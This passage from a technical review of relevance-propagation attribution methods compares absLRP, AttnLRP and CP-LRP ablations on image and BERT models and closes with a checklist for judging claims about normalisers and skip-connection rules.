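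#### The contrastive start as a confound

Comparing absLRP with ordinary LRP doesn't isolate the effect of the starting scores or the denominators, because the two methods differ in both. The GAE scores are for VGG-16 on ImageNet, and contrastive LRP is an approximate stand-in for α1β0 with a contrastive start.

| | Ordinary start | Contrastive start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP denominator | α1β0: 0.001 | Contrastive LRP: 0.120 |
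| absLRP's denominator | Not reported | absLRP: 0.272 |

The step from α1β0 to absLRP changes both the row and the column. Contrastiveness improves from 0.003 to 0.676, while local consistency improves only from 0.318 to 0.396.

The missing score would probably be close to zero, because absLRP's heatmaps should hardly depend on the class without the contrastive start. GAE multiplies local consistency by contrastiveness, so raising local consistency from 0.318 to 0.396 adds only about 0.0002 when contrastiveness is 0.003, but about 0.05 when it is 0.676. The metric itself therefore makes the effect of changing the denominator depend on whether the contrastive start is used.

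So the credit again depends on the order. If the contrastive start comes first, it accounts for 0.119 of the gain and the denominator for 0.152. If the denominator comes first, it accounts for almost none of the gain and the contrastive start for nearly all of it.

The results for RAP offer a cleaner comparison, because Vukadin and colleagues tested it with and without a contrastive version:

| Network | Version | Local consistency | Contrastiveness | GAE |
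|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | RAP | 0.383 | 0.202 | 0.097 |
| VGG-16 | Contrastive RAP | 0.106 | 0.542 | 0.053 |
| ResNet-50 | RAP | 0.004 | 0.109 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-50 | Contrastive RAP | 0.073 | 0.599 | 0.042 |

The contrastive version distinguished classes better on both networks, but on VGG-16 it lost so much local consistency that its GAE score nearly halved. The effect of a contrastive start therefore depends on the propagation rule and the network, so readers can't subtract a fixed amount from absLRP's score to estimate how it would perform without one.

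### Leave-one-out as the reference for transformers

You et al. examined AttnLRP's rule for products, which divides relevance equally, and its rule for softmax as possible sources of error. They used leave-one-out as their main reference.

#### The order of multiplication

Their argument about products starts with the function x₁x₂x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. As with the product a · b · c earlier, equal splits give scores that depend on which two factors the network multiplies first, but leave-one-out doesn't:

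| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The rule therefore violates implementation invariance, which requires that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation. Leave-one-out satisfies this requirement because it uses only inputs and outputs. Sarpong and Commey also note that LRP satisfies it only for standard rules on particular families of architectures, and that custom rules can violate it.

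Attention without softmax allows the same rearrangement, because a network can compute it as (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens. If each product splits relevance equally between its two factors, the values receive half of the relevance in the first order, and the queries and keys a quarter each. In the second order, the queries receive half, and the keys and values a quarter each. Queries belong to the token that the layer is updating, so the order affects how much relevance stays at that token.

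You and colleagues tested implementation invariance on 14 × 14-pixel images of handwritten digits, using two networks that shared all their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. Accuracy was about 85%. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so implementation invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

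With 196 pixels and vectors of length 32, multiplying the queries by the keys first creates a 196 × 196 matrix, while multiplying the keys by the values first creates a 32 × 32 matrix. A programmer might switch the order to save memory and change the explanation without noticing. Sending all relevance through the values avoids the problem here. With the queries and keys held constant, the calculation is linear in the values, so LRP-0 gives the same scores in either order.

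In a standard transformer, softmax fixes the order of multiplication because it applies to the complete product of queries and keys, before multiplication by the values. The digit experiment therefore shows a flaw in the rule but doesn't measure how much that flaw affects ordinary language models.

#### The BERT experiments

You et al. then compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, using versions trained to classify the short reviews in SST and the longer ones in IMDB. They also tested attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps of successive layers. Higher LeRF scores and lower MoRF scores are better.

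| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: LeRF | SST: MoRF | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: LeRF | IMDB: MoRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 1.98 | 2.70 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 2.85 | 1.38 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 |
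| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlated much more strongly with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did. Leave-one-out was the best method at identifying unimportant words but poor at finding the most important ones, and CP-LRP ranked between it and AttnLRP on both tests. AttnLRP would therefore be better for finding the most important words in a short review, despite its lower correlation with leave-one-out.

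On IMDB, the correlations were nearly equal. You et al. suggest that words in longer reviews overlap more in meaning. Masking a single word would then change little, making leave-one-out a weak reference. The two kinds of test also measured different things, because the IMDB removal tests masked blocks of 16 tokens while leave-one-out masked single tokens.

Before calculating the correlations, they divided each set of scores by its sum. Dividing by a negative sum reverses the sign of a correlation, while dividing by a positive sum leaves it unchanged. These reversals could pull an average correlation toward zero and may have contributed to the low values for Integrated Gradients.

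#### Layer by layer

CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant in all 12 layers. To find out where this matters, You and colleagues also applied it to one layer at a time, to the first k layers, and to the last k layers, keeping AttnLRP's rule in the others. Four of these versions form a two-by-two design that covers every combination of the two rules across the two halves of the network. "Gap" is LeRF minus MoRF.

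| Layers with constant attention weights | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7 to 12 | **0.55** | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, the attributions matched leave-one-out best when the weights were held constant only in layers 7 to 12. Changing the first six layers raised the correlation by 0.07 on its own but lowered it by 0.03 when the later layers were also changed. This is the same kind of interaction as in the invented example.

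You et al.'s conclusion that the change helps most in the middle-to-late layers holds for SST, but on IMDB the benefit came from the middle layers alone. The correlation peaked at 0.30 when the change covered the first seven to nine layers. Applying it only to the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20, below AttnLRP's 0.25. It also widened the gap in the IMDB removal test from 6.36 to 6.67, so changing those two layers improved one metric and worsened the other.

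Comparing only complete methods can miss the effect of using different rules in different layers. On SST, AttnLRP seems better than CP-LRP, with a gap of 0.83 against 0.79, but a version with constant weights in layers 2 to 12 and AttnLRP's rule in layer 1 had a gap of 0.98. Changing layer 1 alone raised the gap slightly, to 0.87. The study compared 33 modified versions and its tables give no confidence intervals, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A test on new reviews could show whether the mixed version is really better.

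The ablation in You et al. doesn't isolate the softmax rule, which they call a major source of error. Switching a layer from AttnLRP to CP-LRP removes the relevance of the queries and keys and also doubles the relevance that the values receive. As they note, the difference reflects both the softmax rule and how relevance is split. A version that gives the values half of the relevance and discards the other half would separate the two effects.

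### Why the two ablations disagree

For absLRP, dropping the relevance of queries and keys lowered the score. For AttnLRP, it brought the attributions closer to leave-one-out. The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | Vukadin and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | GAE | Correlation with leave-one-out |
| Model | ViT-Base | BERT-base |
| Data | Photographs | Film reviews |
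| Rule | absLRP, positive contributions only | AttnLRP, positive and negative contributions |
| Result of dropping queries and keys | −14.7% and −34.7% | 0.22 to 0.52 and 0.25 to 0.26 |

Because their rules differ, "dropping queries and keys" refers to different changes in absLRP and AttnLRP. absLRP runs a separate backward pass for each factor of a product and adds up the results, so dropping the queries and keys leaves the relevance of the values in that layer unchanged. AttnLRP divides relevance between the factors, so CP-LRP, which drops the queries and keys, gives the values twice as much as AttnLRP does. The relevance removed also differs, since AttnLRP's softmax rule often produces negative scores for queries and keys, which GAE would ignore anyway.

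The results are therefore compatible, and neither shows whether queries and keys should receive relevance in general. An experiment could help answer this by applying both rules to ViT-Base, each with and without queries and keys, and scoring all four versions with GAE, leave-one-out and a removal test. Leave-one-out would need one run per patch, which is 196 runs for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 19,600 for 100 images.

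### A checklist for claims about normalisers and residual terms

1. Identify the replacement. A normaliser needs a comparison with the same rule and another denominator. A rule for skip connections needs one with the same method and another split, such as the proportional one. A rule that redistributes unassigned relevance needs one that leaves it unassigned.
2. Work out whether the change can affect the metric. Multiplying all final scores by one positive number can't change their order, so it can't improve ABPC.
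3. Look for other differences between the versions, especially the starting relevance, the treatment of negative scores, the resolution of the map and the merging of BatchNorm.
4. Check that every version had the same tuning budget and that the final scores come from inputs the search didn't use.
5. If the method has two new parts, look for all four scores: neither part, each alone, and both.
6. Look for the average difference per input with a confidence interval. If the claim is that a part makes no difference, look for a margin that the researchers chose in advance.
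7. Don't accept better conservation as proof of better faithfulness. A rule can reduce unassigned relevance to zero and still give it to the wrong inputs.
8. Look for a second metric with different assumptions, and for a test of whether the attribution depends on the class.
9. Look for a second architecture. For a skip rule, it should differ in depth or in the kind of block, because errors in the split build up over many additions.
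10. If the rule divides relevance between the factors of a product, check whether rearranging the calculation changes the scores.
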